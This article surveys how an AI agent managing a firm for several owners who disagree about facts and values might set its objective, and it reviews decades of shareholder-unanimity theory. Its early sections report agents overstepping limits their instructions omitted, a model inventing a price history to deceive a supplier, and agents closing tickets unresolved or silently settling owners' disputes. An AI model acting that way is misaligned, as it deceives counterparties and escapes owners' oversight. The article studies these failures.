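# Objective functions for AI-run organizations whose owners disagree about facts and values

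## The problem of one manager with several owners

An objective function is a rule that gives each possible plan a score, and the decision-maker picks the plan with the highest score. A delivery firm may score its routes by how little fuel they burn. In most textbooks, a business scores its plans by profit. An organization with a single owner can base its objective function on that owner's wishes, so far as anyone can put them into words. But many organizations have one manager who decides for several owners, meaning people with a claim on the results and a say over the goal. The manager has to pick one plan even if the owners expect different outcomes or want different things.

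Economists in corporate finance, the study of how firms raise and use money, have worked on this problem since the 1930s. Bianchi, Dana and Jouini trace the study of managers' duties to shareholders back at least to Berle and Means in 1932. They say the first difficulty is defining the shareholders' interest, because a corporation often has many investors with different tastes and beliefs. *Shareholder Unanimity* (Zierhut and Hara, 2025), a survey of fifty years of theory, adds that the people who hold the shares when the manager picks a plan may have sold them by the time it pays off.

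That survey assumes that the manager and shareholders all have the same information, and it leaves out lazy and dishonest managers. The owners are still in conflict, and even a perfectly obedient manager would not change that, because the owners' orders conflict.

### What an AI manager changes

An AI agent is a program that works toward a goal over many steps and can take actions such as sending emails, placing orders and moving money. Some agents already work as managers. In Andon Labs' test *Make Me a Million-Bench*, for example, AI agents run 15 small real businesses and compete for the largest profit.

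Economists usually worry that a manager will act out of self-interest. In an influential 1976 paper, Jensen and Meckling studied the costs that arise when a principal (the person who delegates, such as an owner) hands decisions to someone with different interests or information. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their analysis to software. It argues that an artificial agent's decisions can depart from what the principal wanted even though the agent has no desire for leisure, perks or empire-building, because nobody can write down an objective completely and the agent optimizes the written version. For example, an agent told to "resolve tickets quickly" may close them without resolving the problems.

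People often work under incomplete instructions and mostly cope. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a robot with a hired worker. Both earn a reward for each box they carry across a room, and neither set of instructions mentions a vase that later turns up in the path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward counts only boxes. The worker walks around it because a human contract also has unwritten terms that come from law and custom. If the worker broke the vase, the employer might charge for it or fire the worker, other people might hear about it, and the worker might feel ashamed.

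That robot learned from its reward alone. Current agents run on language models trained on text that includes a great deal about vases, so the open question is whether they act on such knowledge when their instructions leave out a limit. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 computer tasks, in 20,160 runs. Every task set limits on the agent's actions, such as protected information it had to leave alone. With full instructions, the agents finished the work in 77.0% of runs and kept to the limits in 98.7%. When the instructions left out the limits, the agents finished the work in 77.5% of runs and kept to the limits in 4.7%, and no run did both. They seldom stopped to ask. When the instructions left out the goal, completion fell to 13.8%.

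The test is harsh because it scores agents on rules that nobody told them, and it gives no figure for how well people would have guessed those rules. It does suggest that an owner should worry about an agent with a clear target and missing limits, because from outside it looks like an agent that is doing well. Models also differ in what they will do to reach a target. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes AI managers whose task is to make as much money as they can from a vending machine in a simulated year. Claude Opus 5.5 invented a price history to get a discount from a supplier, while GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied.

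Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, point out that AI systems can have effects almost instantly and anywhere in the world, and that a wrong goal matters more as people delegate more often, for higher stakes and with less oversight. They describe delegation as a series of steps in which the principal works out a goal and conveys it, and the agent turns it into action. Owners who disagree get stuck at the first step because they have no single goal to convey. A human manager in that position can sound out each owner, put the decision off, or start small. An AI agent may do the same if its instructions or training lead it to. Otherwise it may settle the disagreement in passing and act.

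### Facts and values

Two sisters planning a family lunch must choose between the garden and the dining room. Both want a dry and cheerful meal, but one puts the chance of rain at 20% and the other at 70%. They disagree about facts, or more precisely about probabilities. Accepting the same forecast, say a 50% chance of rain, would settle that disagreement. But they would still disagree about values if one sister would laugh off a soaked lunch and the other would call the day ruined.

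Values here include an owner's attitude to risk, their patience, and any moral concerns about what the organization does. Facts are in principle open to argument, and some disagreements about them disappear once people talk. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) considers one agent (a robot, a corporation or an AI system) that acts for several principals. It deals with the disagreements that remain when each principal knows what the others believe and no longer wishes to revise their own beliefs. An objective function has to handle these disagreements.

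Economists combine facts and values in a single score called expected utility. A *state* is one complete way the future could turn out, such as rain or no rain. The *utility* of an outcome is a number for how much a person values it. To score a plan, one multiplies the utility of its outcome in each state by the probability of that state, and adds up the results:

expected utility = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + …

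Here p₁ is the probability of state 1, x₁ is what the person receives in that state, and u converts the amount received into utility. The probabilities represent the person's view of the facts, and u represents their values. If u(x) = x, the person cares only about expected money. If the person dislikes risk, each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before. Zierhut and Hara also give a version with two dates, which multiplies the future part by a number between 0 and 1 that is lower for a less patient person.

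### Alice and Bob

Alice and Bob each own half of a firm that an AI agent runs. The agent can choose between two plans. "Expand" pays 200 if demand is high and nothing if demand is low. "Steady" pays 80 either way. Alice thinks the probability of high demand is 0.7 and Bob thinks it is 0.3, and they still disagree after sharing their reasons. Both care only about expected money, and neither can trade.

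| Plan | Firm's payment if demand is high | Firm's payment if demand is low | Value of Alice's half to Alice | Value of Bob's half to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand | 200 | 0 | 0.7 × 100 = 70 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 |
| Steady | 80 | 80 | 40 | 40 |

Alice wants Expand and Bob wants Steady. They have the same values, so they disagree only about a fact, the probability of high demand. An owner who cares only about expected money prefers Expand if that probability is above 0.4 and Steady if it is below.

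The instruction "serve the owners" does not tell the agent what to do when they disagree. "Maximize expected profit" sounds more exact, but it does not specify whose probability to use, so the agent would have to supply one. It would side with Alice if its forecast were 0.45 and with Bob if it were 0.35, and perhaps neither owner would notice that the forecast had settled their dispute. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) warns of a similar risk to clients' money, in which AI agents silently fill gaps in their task with learned defaults or unsupported assumptions, and later decisions then rest on them.

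A manager cannot tell from an owner's choice of plan whether the disagreement is about facts or values. Carol, who owns half of another firm with the same two plans, gives high demand a probability of 0.6. She expects 60 from her half of Expand and 40 from Steady. But she dislikes risk, so her utility is the square root of the money she receives. Her expected utility is 0.6 × √100 = 6 from Expand and √40, about 6.3, from Steady, so she prefers Steady although she expects less money from it. Good news about demand might persuade Bob to choose Expand, but insurance against low demand would do more to persuade Carol, who already thinks high demand is more likely than not.

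A plan is *Pareto optimal* if no alternative is better for one owner without being worse for another, with each owner judging by their own beliefs and values. Critch and Russell assume that principals will look for a Pareto optimal policy before they put an agent to work. This test doesn't settle which plan Alice and Bob should choose, because both plans pass it. Moving from Steady to Expand would leave Bob worse off by 10, and moving from Expand to Steady would leave Alice worse off by 30.

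Steady is no longer Pareto optimal if the owners can make *side payments*, sums that they pay one another as part of an agreement. Suppose Alice pays Bob 20 today in return for Expand. By their own reckonings, Alice ends up with 70 − 20 = 50 and Bob with 30 + 20 = 50, whereas each had 40 under Steady. Any payment between 10 and 30 would leave both better off in their own eyes. *A Bargaining Theory of the Firm* models owners who bargain over the plan and such payments together, before anyone knows which state will occur.

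Economists use the term *unanimity* when no owner would gain from changing the manager's plan, and Zierhut and Hara distinguish versions with and without side payments. Without side payments, the condition is that no owner would change the plan if given the power to do so alone. Neither plan meets it, because Alice would drop Steady and Bob would drop Expand. With side payments, Expand meets the condition because Bob would gain only 10 from a switch to Steady, which is not enough to compensate Alice for her loss of 30.

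The bargain doesn't change the owners' disagreement about demand. If Bob's probability is right, Expand brings in 60 on average and Steady brings in 80, so the two owners have agreed to a plan that earns them 20 less in total, on average.

### Prices for the future

A *state price* is today's market price of one unit of money that is paid only if a given state occurs. For example, a ticket might pay one euro only if it rains on Saturday. If it sells for 30 cents today, the state price of rain is 0.30. The price depends on how likely people think the state is and on how much they would need money if it occurs. People will pay extra for money that arrives in bad times, which is why householders buy fire insurance that costs more than it pays out on average.

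In a *complete market*, people can buy and sell, for each state, a payment made only in that state; any other market is incomplete. These payments don't have to be sold separately, as long as traders can construct them from the assets on sale. Suppose that Alice and Bob can now trade, and that the market offers only shares in their firm and a bond that pays 1 in every state. Suppose also that anyone can sell short, which means selling the payments of a share without owning it.

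If the firm runs Expand, a 1/200 share of it pays 1 when demand is high and nothing when demand is low. Buying a bond and shorting that same share pays 1 only when demand is low. Traders can therefore buy a payment in either state alone, so the market is complete. If the firm runs Steady, its shares pay a total of 80 in both states, the same as 80 bonds. No mix of shares and bonds then pays more in one state than in the other, so the market is incomplete.

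So the manager's own choice of plan can determine which prices exist. Zierhut and Hara show more generally that in an incomplete market, many different sets of state prices fit the observed prices, and these sets give different values for any plan whose payments traders cannot copy. An agent that runs Steady has no market price for valuing Expand.

### Votes and prices

One of two broad approaches to setting the objective function of a firm with several owners is to let them vote. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, argue that managers should follow their investors' preferences, and suggest shareholder voting on corporate policy as one way to achieve this. In *Majority Choice and the Objective Function of the Firm Under Uncertainty*, the firm looks for a production plan that a majority of its initial shareholders will always approve.

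The other is to use market prices. The manager picks the plan with the highest *market value*, which is what the firm's future payments would sell for today, less what they cost to produce. Zierhut and Hara call this the traditional textbook answer. If payments under high demand and payments under low demand each had a price, those prices would give Expand and Steady one market value each, whatever Alice and Bob believed.

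## Market value as the goal all owners share, 1930 to 1979

The case for market value starts with a single owner who can foresee exactly what each plan will earn. In *The Theory of Interest*, Fisher (1930) describes a landowner who can use land for mining, farming or forestry. Mining brings in $2,000 in the first year and $200 less each year until the mine runs out after ten years. Farming brings in $450 a year forever. Forestry brings in nothing for two years, $300 in the third, $400 in the fourth, and $500 a year from then on. Farming seems best for an owner who wants a steady income, and forestry for a patient one.

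Fisher showed that both should choose the mine if they can borrow and lend freely at 5% interest. The *present value* of an income is the sum a person would have to lend today to receive the same income. At 5%, mining has a present value of $9,110, farming $9,000 and forestry $8,820. A loan changes when the owner gets money but not the present value of the whole income, because the loan and its repayments have equal present values. The owner who wants a steady income can run the mine, lend out most of the early earnings, and live on $455.50 a year forever, compared with $450 from the farm. The patient owner can use loans to match the timing of the forest's income and, from the fifth year, get $516 a year instead of $500.

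Economists call this Fisher's separation theorem, because the owner can choose what to produce separately from when to spend the money. The example has one owner, but the reasoning also works for several. A patient and an impatient co-owner disagree about values, yet both want the mine. Their manager needs to know the rate of interest and doesn't need to know how patient they are. A different rate can change the best plan for both of them, as Fisher's present values show:

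| Use of the land | At 5% interest | At 4.5% | At 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | $9,110 | $9,280 | $9,450 |
| Farming | $9,000 | $10,000 | $11,250 |
| Forestry | $8,820 | $9,920 | $11,300 |

Fisher admitted that it was a "violent" assumption that people could borrow freely. People whose whole wealth is a young forest, and who can't borrow against it, would have to sell some of it or starve. Without loans, the timing of income matters again, so a patient owner and an impatient one may want different plans.

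### From dates to states

The landowner moves money between years, but under uncertainty an owner also needs to move money between possible states of the world. In *The Role of Securities in the Optimal Allocation of Risk-bearing*, first presented in Paris in 1952, Arrow (1964) imagined a separate security for each state, which pays one unit of money if that state occurs and sells at that state's price. Any other asset is a bundle of these securities. In his model the state prices add up to 1, because holding one security of each type guarantees one unit of money. The traders don't have to agree about the facts, since each acts on their own probabilities.

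Arrow left production out of his model. To add a firm, take one owner's budget when there are two states:

x₀ + q₁x₁ + q₂x₂ = W + s × V

The left side shows what the owner buys, where x₀ is spending today, x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of money to have in each state, and q₁ and q₂ are the state prices. The right side shows what the owner has available to spend, where W is today's value of everything they own apart from the firm, s is their share of the firm, and V is the firm's market value. If the firm pays y₁ in state 1 or y₂ in state 2, and spends c on production today, then V = q₁y₁ + q₂y₂ − c.

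The firm's plan affects this budget only through V, the firm's market value. Suppose a new plan raises V by 10 and the owner holds half the firm. The owner can still afford everything they were going to buy, and has 5 left over to spend today or set aside for either state. Anyone who prefers more money to less is better off, whatever their probabilities, patience or attitude to risk. The same is true of every other owner, so they all want the plan with the highest market value.

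Papadopoulos (2003), in *Corporate Control and Investment Decisions under Uncertainty with Incomplete Markets*, points out that it then makes no difference who owns the firm. The manager can find the best plan from the firm's technology and market prices alone.

### Alice and Bob with a market

Suppose Alice and Bob can buy or sell, for each of the two states, a claim that pays 1 only in that state. Each claim costs 0.5, whichever plan their agent runs. Many other people trade at the same prices, and nobody may promise money that they won't have. The market value of Expand is then 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 0 = 100, and that of Steady is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 80 = 80.

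Under Expand, each half of the firm is worth 50. Alice's half pays 100 if demand is high. She gives high demand a probability of 0.7, so she keeps her half and expects 0.7 × 100 = 70. Bob gives low demand a probability of 0.7, so he sells his 100 high-demand payments for 50, uses the money to buy 100 low-demand payments, and also expects 70. Under Steady, each half is worth 40, which buys 80 payments in the state its owner thinks more likely, so each owner expects 0.7 × 80 = 56.

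| Plan | Market value of the firm | Value of each half | Alice holds, after trading | Bob holds, after trading | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand | 100 | 50 | 100 if demand is high | 100 if demand is low | 70 |
| Steady | 80 | 40 | 80 if demand is high | 80 if demand is low | 56 |

Both owners now want Expand, although they still disagree about demand. Bob thinks whoever bought his high-demand payments paid too much. Under Expand, each owner can make the same bet as under Steady, but a quarter larger, just as the mine gave the landowner a larger version of the farm's income.

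If the owners trade at these prices, they receive a combined 100 in either state under Expand and 80 under Steady. Expand is therefore better for the pair whoever is right about demand, which was not true under the bargain with side payments.

With the same market, Carol would also favor Expand, although she gave high demand a probability of 0.6 and disliked the risk of Expand. Her half of Expand is worth 50, which buys about 69 payments for high demand and 31 for low demand, for an expected utility of about 7.2. The most she can get with the 40 from Steady is about 6.5. Because she can insure herself in the market, she no longer needs the firm to avoid risk for her.

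The agent doesn't need its own forecast of demand either. It multiplies payments by state prices and picks the larger total.

### The conditions for agreement

Azar and Vives (2018) put the result in one sentence: with price-taking firms and complete markets, a firm's owners unanimously want it to maximize its own profit. A price-taker is a buyer or seller too small to affect prices. Spelled out, the argument requires all of the following:

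- Owners can trade as much as their budgets allow at the going prices, and the firm's choice of plan doesn't change any price that matters to them.
- Owners can buy and sell every payment that a plan might add or remove.
- The firm affects its owners only through their income. This excludes owners who live next to its factory, for example, or who mind what it does to other people.
- Owners agree on what each plan would pay in each state. Alice and Bob disagree about how likely high demand is, but both accept that Expand would then pay 200.

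The argument for maximizing market value assumes that the firm does not change prices, which is easy to miss. Zierhut and Hara criticize economists who argued that a higher market value must be good for owners because it adds to the right-hand side of their budget constraint. State prices also appear on the left-hand side, so a plan that changes them also changes what an owner's money will buy.

Suppose Expand supplies so many high-demand payments that their price falls to 0.42 and the price of low-demand payments rises to 0.58. Expand is then worth 84, still more than Steady's 80 at the old prices. Alice keeps her half and expects 70, as before. Bob sells his half for 42, which buys about 72 low-demand payments, so he expects about 51. He would expect 56 under Steady, so he prefers it even though Expand has the higher market value.

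### Owners who are also customers

Monopoly is a more familiar reason for owners to disagree. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *Stockholder Unanimity in Making Production and Financial Decisions*, use the example of a firm that owns the only well. Each customer buys too little to affect the price of water, but the firm knows it must lower the price to sell twice as much.

Suppose the firm has no costs and can sell 120 units of water at a price of 1, or 80 units at a price of 2. Dora and Emil own half each. The higher price raises profit from 120 to 160, so each receives 20 more. Dora buys 10 units for her house at either price, so she pays 10 more for water and ends up 10 better off. Emil buys 30 units for his laundry at either price, so he pays 30 more and ends up 10 worse off.

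If each increase of 1 in the price cuts sales by 40 units, profit is highest at a price of 2. Dora would do best at 1.75 and Emil at 1.25, counting both their profits and their water bills. Neither wants the firm to maximize its market value, and they disagree about which price to charge instead. This conflict doesn't arise when a firm faces many competitors, because its plan has no effect on what its owners pay as customers.

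### Spanning

Complete markets are a strong assumption, since there may be far more states than assets. Several papers in 1974 showed that owners can agree under much weaker conditions. Ekern and Wilson (1974), in *On the Theory of the Firm in an Economy with Incomplete Markets*, found that if one owner approves of a decision, all will, provided that the decision doesn't alter the set of returns available in the whole economy. Under this condition, which economists call *spanning*, traders can already copy the payments of any new plan by combining assets on the market.

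Suppose demand can be high, middling or low, and the only assets are a bond that pays 1 in every state and a rival firm's share that pays 4, 2 or 0. Two assets are too few for a complete market with three states. But a plan that pays 5, 3 or 1 pays the same as one bond plus one share, so its market value is the price of the two together, less its costs. No combination of the bond and the share matches a plan that pays only if demand is middling, so that plan has no single market value.

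The condition is easiest to meet for a firm that can grow or shrink but can't change what it does. Zierhut and Hara trace this case to a 1967 paper by Peter Diamond. An example is a farm that can only plant more or less of the same wheat. If the farm's shares are traded, every plan with a harvest is a larger or smaller copy of something that people already trade.

Whether spanning holds can also depend on the firm's current plan. If only a bond and shares in Alice and Bob's firm can be traded, spanning holds when the agent is running Expand but not when it is running Steady. Zierhut and Hara therefore distinguish the 1974 condition, which counts the firm's own shares among the assets, from a stricter one, which requires other assets alone to be enough to copy every plan.

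Even with spanning, owners can disagree if some are about to trade. A plan that raises the share price is good for owners who want to sell and bad for those who want to buy more. According to Grossman and Stiglitz, Ekern and Wilson avoided this problem by considering owners who already hold the number of shares they want. Those owners agree on whether to change the plan, but they don't necessarily want the highest market value. Hayne Leland, in another 1974 paper, also assumed that owners had finished trading.

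Radner (1974), in *A Note on Unanimity of Stockholders' Preferences among Alternative Production Plans*, extended the result to owners who will still trade. Grossman and Stiglitz explain that this requires the further assumption that the firm can't change the price of the payments it produces, an assumption Leland had also used in a 1973 report. The share price then rises by exactly what the extra payments are worth, so buyers pay a fair price for them and every owner wants the highest market value. Grossman and Stiglitz add that owners who are content with their shares today may want to trade when news arrives, before the plan pays off. Spanning is then not enough without the assumption about prices.

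Ekern and Wilson also found agreement among owners who care only about the average and the variance (a measure of spread) of their returns. In Zierhut and Hara's version of this case, all the owners use the same probabilities, so it covers owners who differ in their attitude to risk but not Alice and Bob, who use different probabilities.

### Routine plans and new ideas

Satterthwaite (1981), in *On the Scope of the Stockholder Unanimity Theorems*, argues that the profit motive will make many of the necessary payments tradable. If one person values a payment in some state at 0.4 and another values it at 0.6, a third can buy it from the first for 0.45, sell it to the second for 0.55, and keep the difference. If trading costs nothing, people will keep creating securities until there is a price for every event that affects what firms earn under their current plans.

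A security can't pay out on an event that nobody will observe. Satterthwaite gives the example of a new way to smelt iron ore that has worked in a pilot plant but has not been tried at fifty times that size. If no firm builds the large plant, nobody will find out whether it would have worked. Equally qualified engineers may disagree about its chances even after they have shared all their information.

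Some unobserved risks cause less trouble. A firm that wants to extend its factory may not know whether the soil is stable, but the owners would probably all accept an engineer's report. Satterthwaite concludes that owners are likely to agree about routine projects and to split over truly innovative ones. This seriously limits market value as a way to settle disagreements about facts, because disagreements about a new technology are the kind likely to persist after discussion.

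### Small firms in a large economy

Hart (1979), in *On Shareholder Unanimity in Large Stock Market Economies*, proved that if each firm is negligible relative to the whole economy, its owners will want it to maximize market value, whether or not spanning holds. As Zierhut and Hara explain the model, the numbers of people and active firms grow together until a change in one firm's plan has almost no effect on prices.

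Grossman and Stiglitz doubt that having a large number of customers is enough to make a firm a price-taker. As they describe Hart's view, if a fixed amount of water is spread over an enormous number of people, each gets almost none, so doubling the supply barely changes what a little more is worth to anyone. They reply that a person's water can be a tiny part of the total and still a large part of what that person needs. Anyone who had to make do with half as much would pay much more for an extra glass. Zierhut and Hara object that the proof relies on many special assumptions, including that each production plan leads to only one possible set of market outcomes. It is hard to tell which economies would satisfy all of these assumptions.

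Hart pointed out that owners who share this goal may still disagree about how to reach it. Without spanning, some of the prices needed to compare plans don't exist, so owners have to guess them. If Alice and Bob had no market in high-demand payments, Alice might guess that investors would pay more for the firm under Expand, while Bob might guess they would pay more under Steady. Both could tell the agent to maximize market value and still want different plans.

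## Averaging the owners' own valuations when markets are incomplete, 1974 to 2025

Hart's owners had to guess the prices that an incomplete market leaves out, and those guesses can differ widely. Suppose Alice and Bob's agent runs Steady, and people can trade only the firm's shares and a bond that costs 1 today and pays 1 in either state. The agent can tell from the bond's price that the two state prices add up to 1. The shares pay 80 in either state, so their price of 80 adds no information. State prices of 0.3 for high demand and 0.7 for low demand fit both prices, but so do 0.6 and 0.4. Expand is worth 60 if the high-demand price is 0.3 and 120 if it is 0.6, while Steady is worth 80 in both cases.

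This is why Hart and Grossman (1979) wrote in *A Theory of Competitive Equilibrium in Stock Market Economies* that profit maximization is not well-defined in an incomplete market. An agent told to maximize market value would have to make up the missing prices.

Even a manager who could foresee the share price under every plan might serve the owners badly by maximizing the firm's value after costs. Bejan (2008), in *Production and financial decisions under uncertainty*, describes two people who each own half of a firm and have one unit of money today. Their only income tomorrow will come from the firm, and they can trade only its shares. If the firm spends k on production today, its shares sell for 2 − k, because the owners have less money left to buy them. After costs, the firm is worth 2 − 2k, which is highest if it produces nothing. But that leaves both owners with no income tomorrow, the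 worst outcome for each. Both would prefer the firm to spend two-thirds of a unit, though they disagree about which of tomorrow's possible states it should produce more for.

### What a payment is worth to one owner

If market prices can't score the plans, a manager can turn to the owners' own valuations. An owner's *personal state price* is the amount of money today that the owner would give up for one more unit of money in a given state. Economists call it a marginal rate of substitution. For an owner who maximizes expected utility, it is

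personal price of state s = ρ × pₛ × u′(xₛ) / u₀′(x₀)

Here pₛ is the probability that the owner gives to state s, and ρ is the owner's patience. u′(xₛ) is the extra utility from a little more money in that state, and u₀′(x₀) is the extra utility from a little more money today. The formula combines the owner's view of the facts and values into one number. Alice and Bob care only about expected money, and if we assume they also don't mind waiting, their personal state prices equal their probabilities. Alice's are 0.7 for high demand and 0.3 for low demand, and Bob's are the reverse.

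Carol's personal prices change with the plan because she dislikes risk. Under Steady she receives 40 in both states, so if she values a bond at 1, her personal prices equal her probabilities, 0.6 for high demand and 0.4 for low demand. At those prices Expand looks better than Steady, but the prices are accurate only for small changes, and Carol prefers Steady to a complete switch to Expand. If the agent could mix the two plans, she would want it to move part of the business to Expand. She would then have less money in the low-demand state and value it more. Her personal price for high demand would fall to 0.4 with about 62% of the business in Expand, and she would not want to go further. The theory relies on such mixtures and usually assumes that a firm can choose any blend of two feasible plans.

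Trade makes owners agree on the value of the assets they can buy and sell. An owner who thinks a share is worth more than its price will buy more, and each purchase makes the next share less valuable to that owner, until the owner's valuation falls to the price. Zierhut and Hara explain that owners therefore agree on the value of every payment that traders can construct from assets on the market, but can disagree about all others. For example, Alice and Bob agree that a bond is worth 1 and that Steady is worth 80, but Alice values Expand at 140 and Bob values it at 60.

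### Two weighted averages

Drèze (1974), in *Investment Under Private Ownership*, proposed a compromise between such valuations. The manager averages them, giving each owner a weight equal to the share of the firm that the owner holds after trading. Hart and Grossman used the shares that the owners held before trading. With two states, the rules are:

Drèze value = Σᵢ θᵢ × (πᵢ₁y₁ + πᵢ₂y₂) − c

Grossman-Hart value = Σᵢ δᵢ × (πᵢ₁y₁ + πᵢ₂y₂) − c

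The plan pays y₁ or y₂ and costs c today. Owner i has personal state prices πᵢ₁ and πᵢ₂, an initial share δᵢ and a final share θᵢ. Σᵢ is the sum over all owners. In a complete market everyone has the same personal state prices, so both formulas give the market value.

To see where the weights come from, consider a small change of plan that raises the cost by Δc and the price of the whole firm by ΔQ. Let vᵢ be what the extra payments of the whole firm are worth at owner i's personal prices. The owner's gain, in today's money, is

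δᵢ × (ΔQ − Δc) + θᵢ × (vᵢ − ΔQ)

The first term is the gain on the shares the owner holds before trading, minus the owner's part of the cost. The second is the gain on the shares the owner holds after trading, minus the higher price paid for them. *Ownership structure and control in incomplete market economies with transferable utility* (Dierker and Dierker, 2011) uses this breakdown to compare the two rules.

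Drèze's owners judge the plan after the market has closed, when they can no longer trade, so the share price doesn't matter to them. Because they can make side payments today, a change can benefit all of them if their total gains exceed their total losses. If they bear the cost in proportion to their final shares, the total gain is the sum of θᵢvᵢ minus Δc, which is the change in the Drèze value.

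Hart and Grossman's owners decide before the market opens. They can also make side payments today, but they have to predict how the plan will affect the share price. The rule assumes that each owner expects the price to rise by vᵢ, their own valuation of the change. The second term then disappears, and the gains add up to the sum of δᵢvᵢ minus Δc.

Drèze, Lachiri and Minelli (2007), in *Shareholder-efficient production plans in a multi-period economy*, call it "egocentric" for an owner to expect the market to value future profits as the owner does. They imagine a terminally ill owner with no heirs, to whom profits after death may be worth nothing. It would be absurd for this owner to conclude that the market won't pay for those profits. Their own version lets owners use any theory of share prices that fits the prices they observe. Each owner reports what extra profit in each state would be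 worth to them, counting both dividends and the effect on the price of shares they plan to trade, and the firm adds up the reports.

The group choosing the plan doesn't need a theory of share prices if it includes everyone who holds shares before or after trading. The shares held before trading add up to 1, as do those held after, so ΔQ cancels out of the group's total gain, because sellers gain from a higher price what buyers lose. Dierker and Dierker show that to maximize its total gain, such a group should follow the Drèze rule even when it decides before trading.

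### The average for Alice and Bob

Alice and Bob each own half the firm and don't trade their shares, so both rules give the same answer. The average of 0.7 and 0.3 is 0.5, which makes Expand worth 100 and Steady 80, so the agent should choose Expand.

The difference of 20 is Alice's gain of 30 minus Bob's loss of 10, so the rule favors Expand for the same reason that the two owners could strike a bargain. But an agent that follows the rule without arranging a side payment leaves Bob 10 worse off. The Drèze rule excludes plans that the owners could improve on by paying one another, but Dierker, Dierker and Grodal (1999) stress in *Incomplete Markets and the Firm* that these side payments are only potential.

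The result also depends on how much of the firm each owner holds. If Alice owned only 20%, the average would be 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38, and Expand would be worth 76. She would gain 12 from Expand and Bob would lose 16, so she couldn't afford to compensate him. The agent should choose Expand only if Alice owns more than a quarter.

The 0.5 is a price that balances what the owners would pay for the plan, not a forecast. Neither owner believes it, and the agent may have good evidence for another figure. With Carol as an owner, the price would also reflect her dislike of risk. Later theorems address when a group can combine its beliefs separately from its values.

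### How the rules can go wrong

The two rules can give different plans when people trade. Dierker and Dierker study an economy with two types of people, represented here by Fern and Gus. Fern's utility is her money today plus 2 log x₁ + log x₂, and Gus's is his money today plus log x₁ + 2 log x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are each person's income tomorrow in states 1 and 2. So Fern cares more about state 1 and Gus about state 2. Their only income tomorrow comes from a firm that can produce any amount for either state at a cost of 1 per unit. Whatever the firm produces, its shares sell for a total of 6, and Fern and Gus buy half each.

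The Drèze rule gives equal weight to Fern and Gus, and the firm produces 3 units for each state. If Fern started with 90% of the shares, the Grossman-Hart rule gives 3.8 units for state 1 and 2.2 for state 2. Both plans cost 6, so the firm makes no profit and the initial shares bring in no money, yet they determine the plan under the Grossman-Hart rule.

| Plan | Output in state 1 | Output in state 2 | Fern's gain over the Drèze plan | Gus's gain over the Drèze plan |
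|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drèze | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grossman-Hart, if Fern starts with 90% | 3.8 | 2.2 | 0.16 | −0.38 |

If Gus paid Fern 0.25 to switch from the Grossman-Hart plan, both would be better off. The rule misses this deal because it assumes that Fern and Gus each expect the share price to follow their own valuation. The price stays at 6, so those expectations would be wrong for every change of plan.

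The Drèze rule has a different weakness. It treats the owners' shares as fixed. Dierker and colleagues compare this to a town planning a free road to one of two cities. A resident who would often drive to the first city might never visit the second, so the town can't judge a road to the second by how often people would use a road to the first. Similarly, an owner who wants half of a safe firm may want none of a risky one. A plan satisfies the rule if no small change can improve it while shares stay the same. In one example from Dierker and colleagues, the plan that satisfies the rule gives the owners a smaller total surplus than any other plan once they can adjust their shares.

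### Four tests of agreement

Zierhut and Hara sort the theory's many versions of unanimity by whether owners judge the plan before or after they trade, and by whether they act alone (the individual tests) or as a group that can make side payments (the group tests). Before trading, the initial owners take into account how the plan will change prices. After trading, the final owners can only compare plans that cost the same, since the firm has already spent the money. The table shows conditions under which a firm can pass each test.

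| | No owner would change the plan alone | No change with side payments would benefit every owner |
|---|---|---|
| Before trading | Other assets can copy every plan, and the firm's plan doesn't affect prices | Other assets can copy every plan, everyone in the economy starts with shares, and the firm maximizes market value |
| After trading | Traders can copy every plan, counting the firm's own shares, and the firm maximizes market value | The firm follows the Drèze rule |

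The group test after trading is the easiest to pass, because it requires no particular technology or set of assets. Even so, an economy may have no equilibrium in which firms follow the Drèze rule. The chosen plan can change what people can trade, and their trades then change the weights in the average.

In the group test before trading, it matters that everyone starts with shares, because the initial owners could otherwise gain at the expense of outside buyers. Dierker and Dierker find that a firm run by its initial owners tends to sell its shares for more than the marginal cost of its output. If the final owners run the firm and some of the initial owners who pay its costs have no say, the shares tend to sell for less.

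The individual test before trading is the hardest to pass, and a plan can fail it even if the owners agree on every fact. Zierhut and Hara give an example in which people care only about the average and variance of their income, can trade a riskless bond, and own a firm that can expand at constant cost. Suppose Hana and Ivo each start with half the firm. Hana is more tolerant of risk, so she will hold 60% after trading. The plan that maximizes their combined utility passes the other three tests. But if Hana could choose alone, the firm's payments would vary 25% more around their average than under that plan, and if Ivo could, they would vary about 17% less. Risk lowers the price of a share by more than it lowers the share's value to Hana, so as a buyer she wants more risk. Ivo is selling, so he wants less. They would agree only if each started with the share they wanted to keep, or if the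 best plan had no risk.

### Letting the highest bidder set the price

Averaging assumes that the present owners will keep the firm whichever plan it adopts. Louis Makowski suggested in 1983 that a firm should instead value each plan at the highest price that anyone in the economy would pay for it. Bisin, Clementi and Gottardi (2016), in *Equilibrium Corporate Finance and Intermediation*, proved that when plans are valued this way, all owners want the firm to maximize its value, even though markets are incomplete. They argue that the Drèze and Grossman-Hart rules ignore the possibility of selling the firm to people who like the new plan better.

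Suppose many other investors share Alice's view of demand. Expand is then worth 140 to the highest bidders, and Steady is worth 80. If the agent announces Expand, Bob can sell his half for 70, more than the 40 he would get from Steady. Because he can sell, he agrees to Expand without compensation from Alice. The price of 140 depends on what the most hopeful investors believe, whether or not they are right.

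The result requires many small firms, so that no single plan affects what people are willing to pay. The basic model also bans short selling. Without the ban, investors like Bob would all want to sell Expand short at 140, and the price would not last. *Capital Structure and Hedging Demand with Incomplete Markets* (Bisin, Clementi and Gottardi, 2025) uses the same result to study how much firms borrow, and allows financial intermediaries to sell short positions on the firms' debt at a cost.

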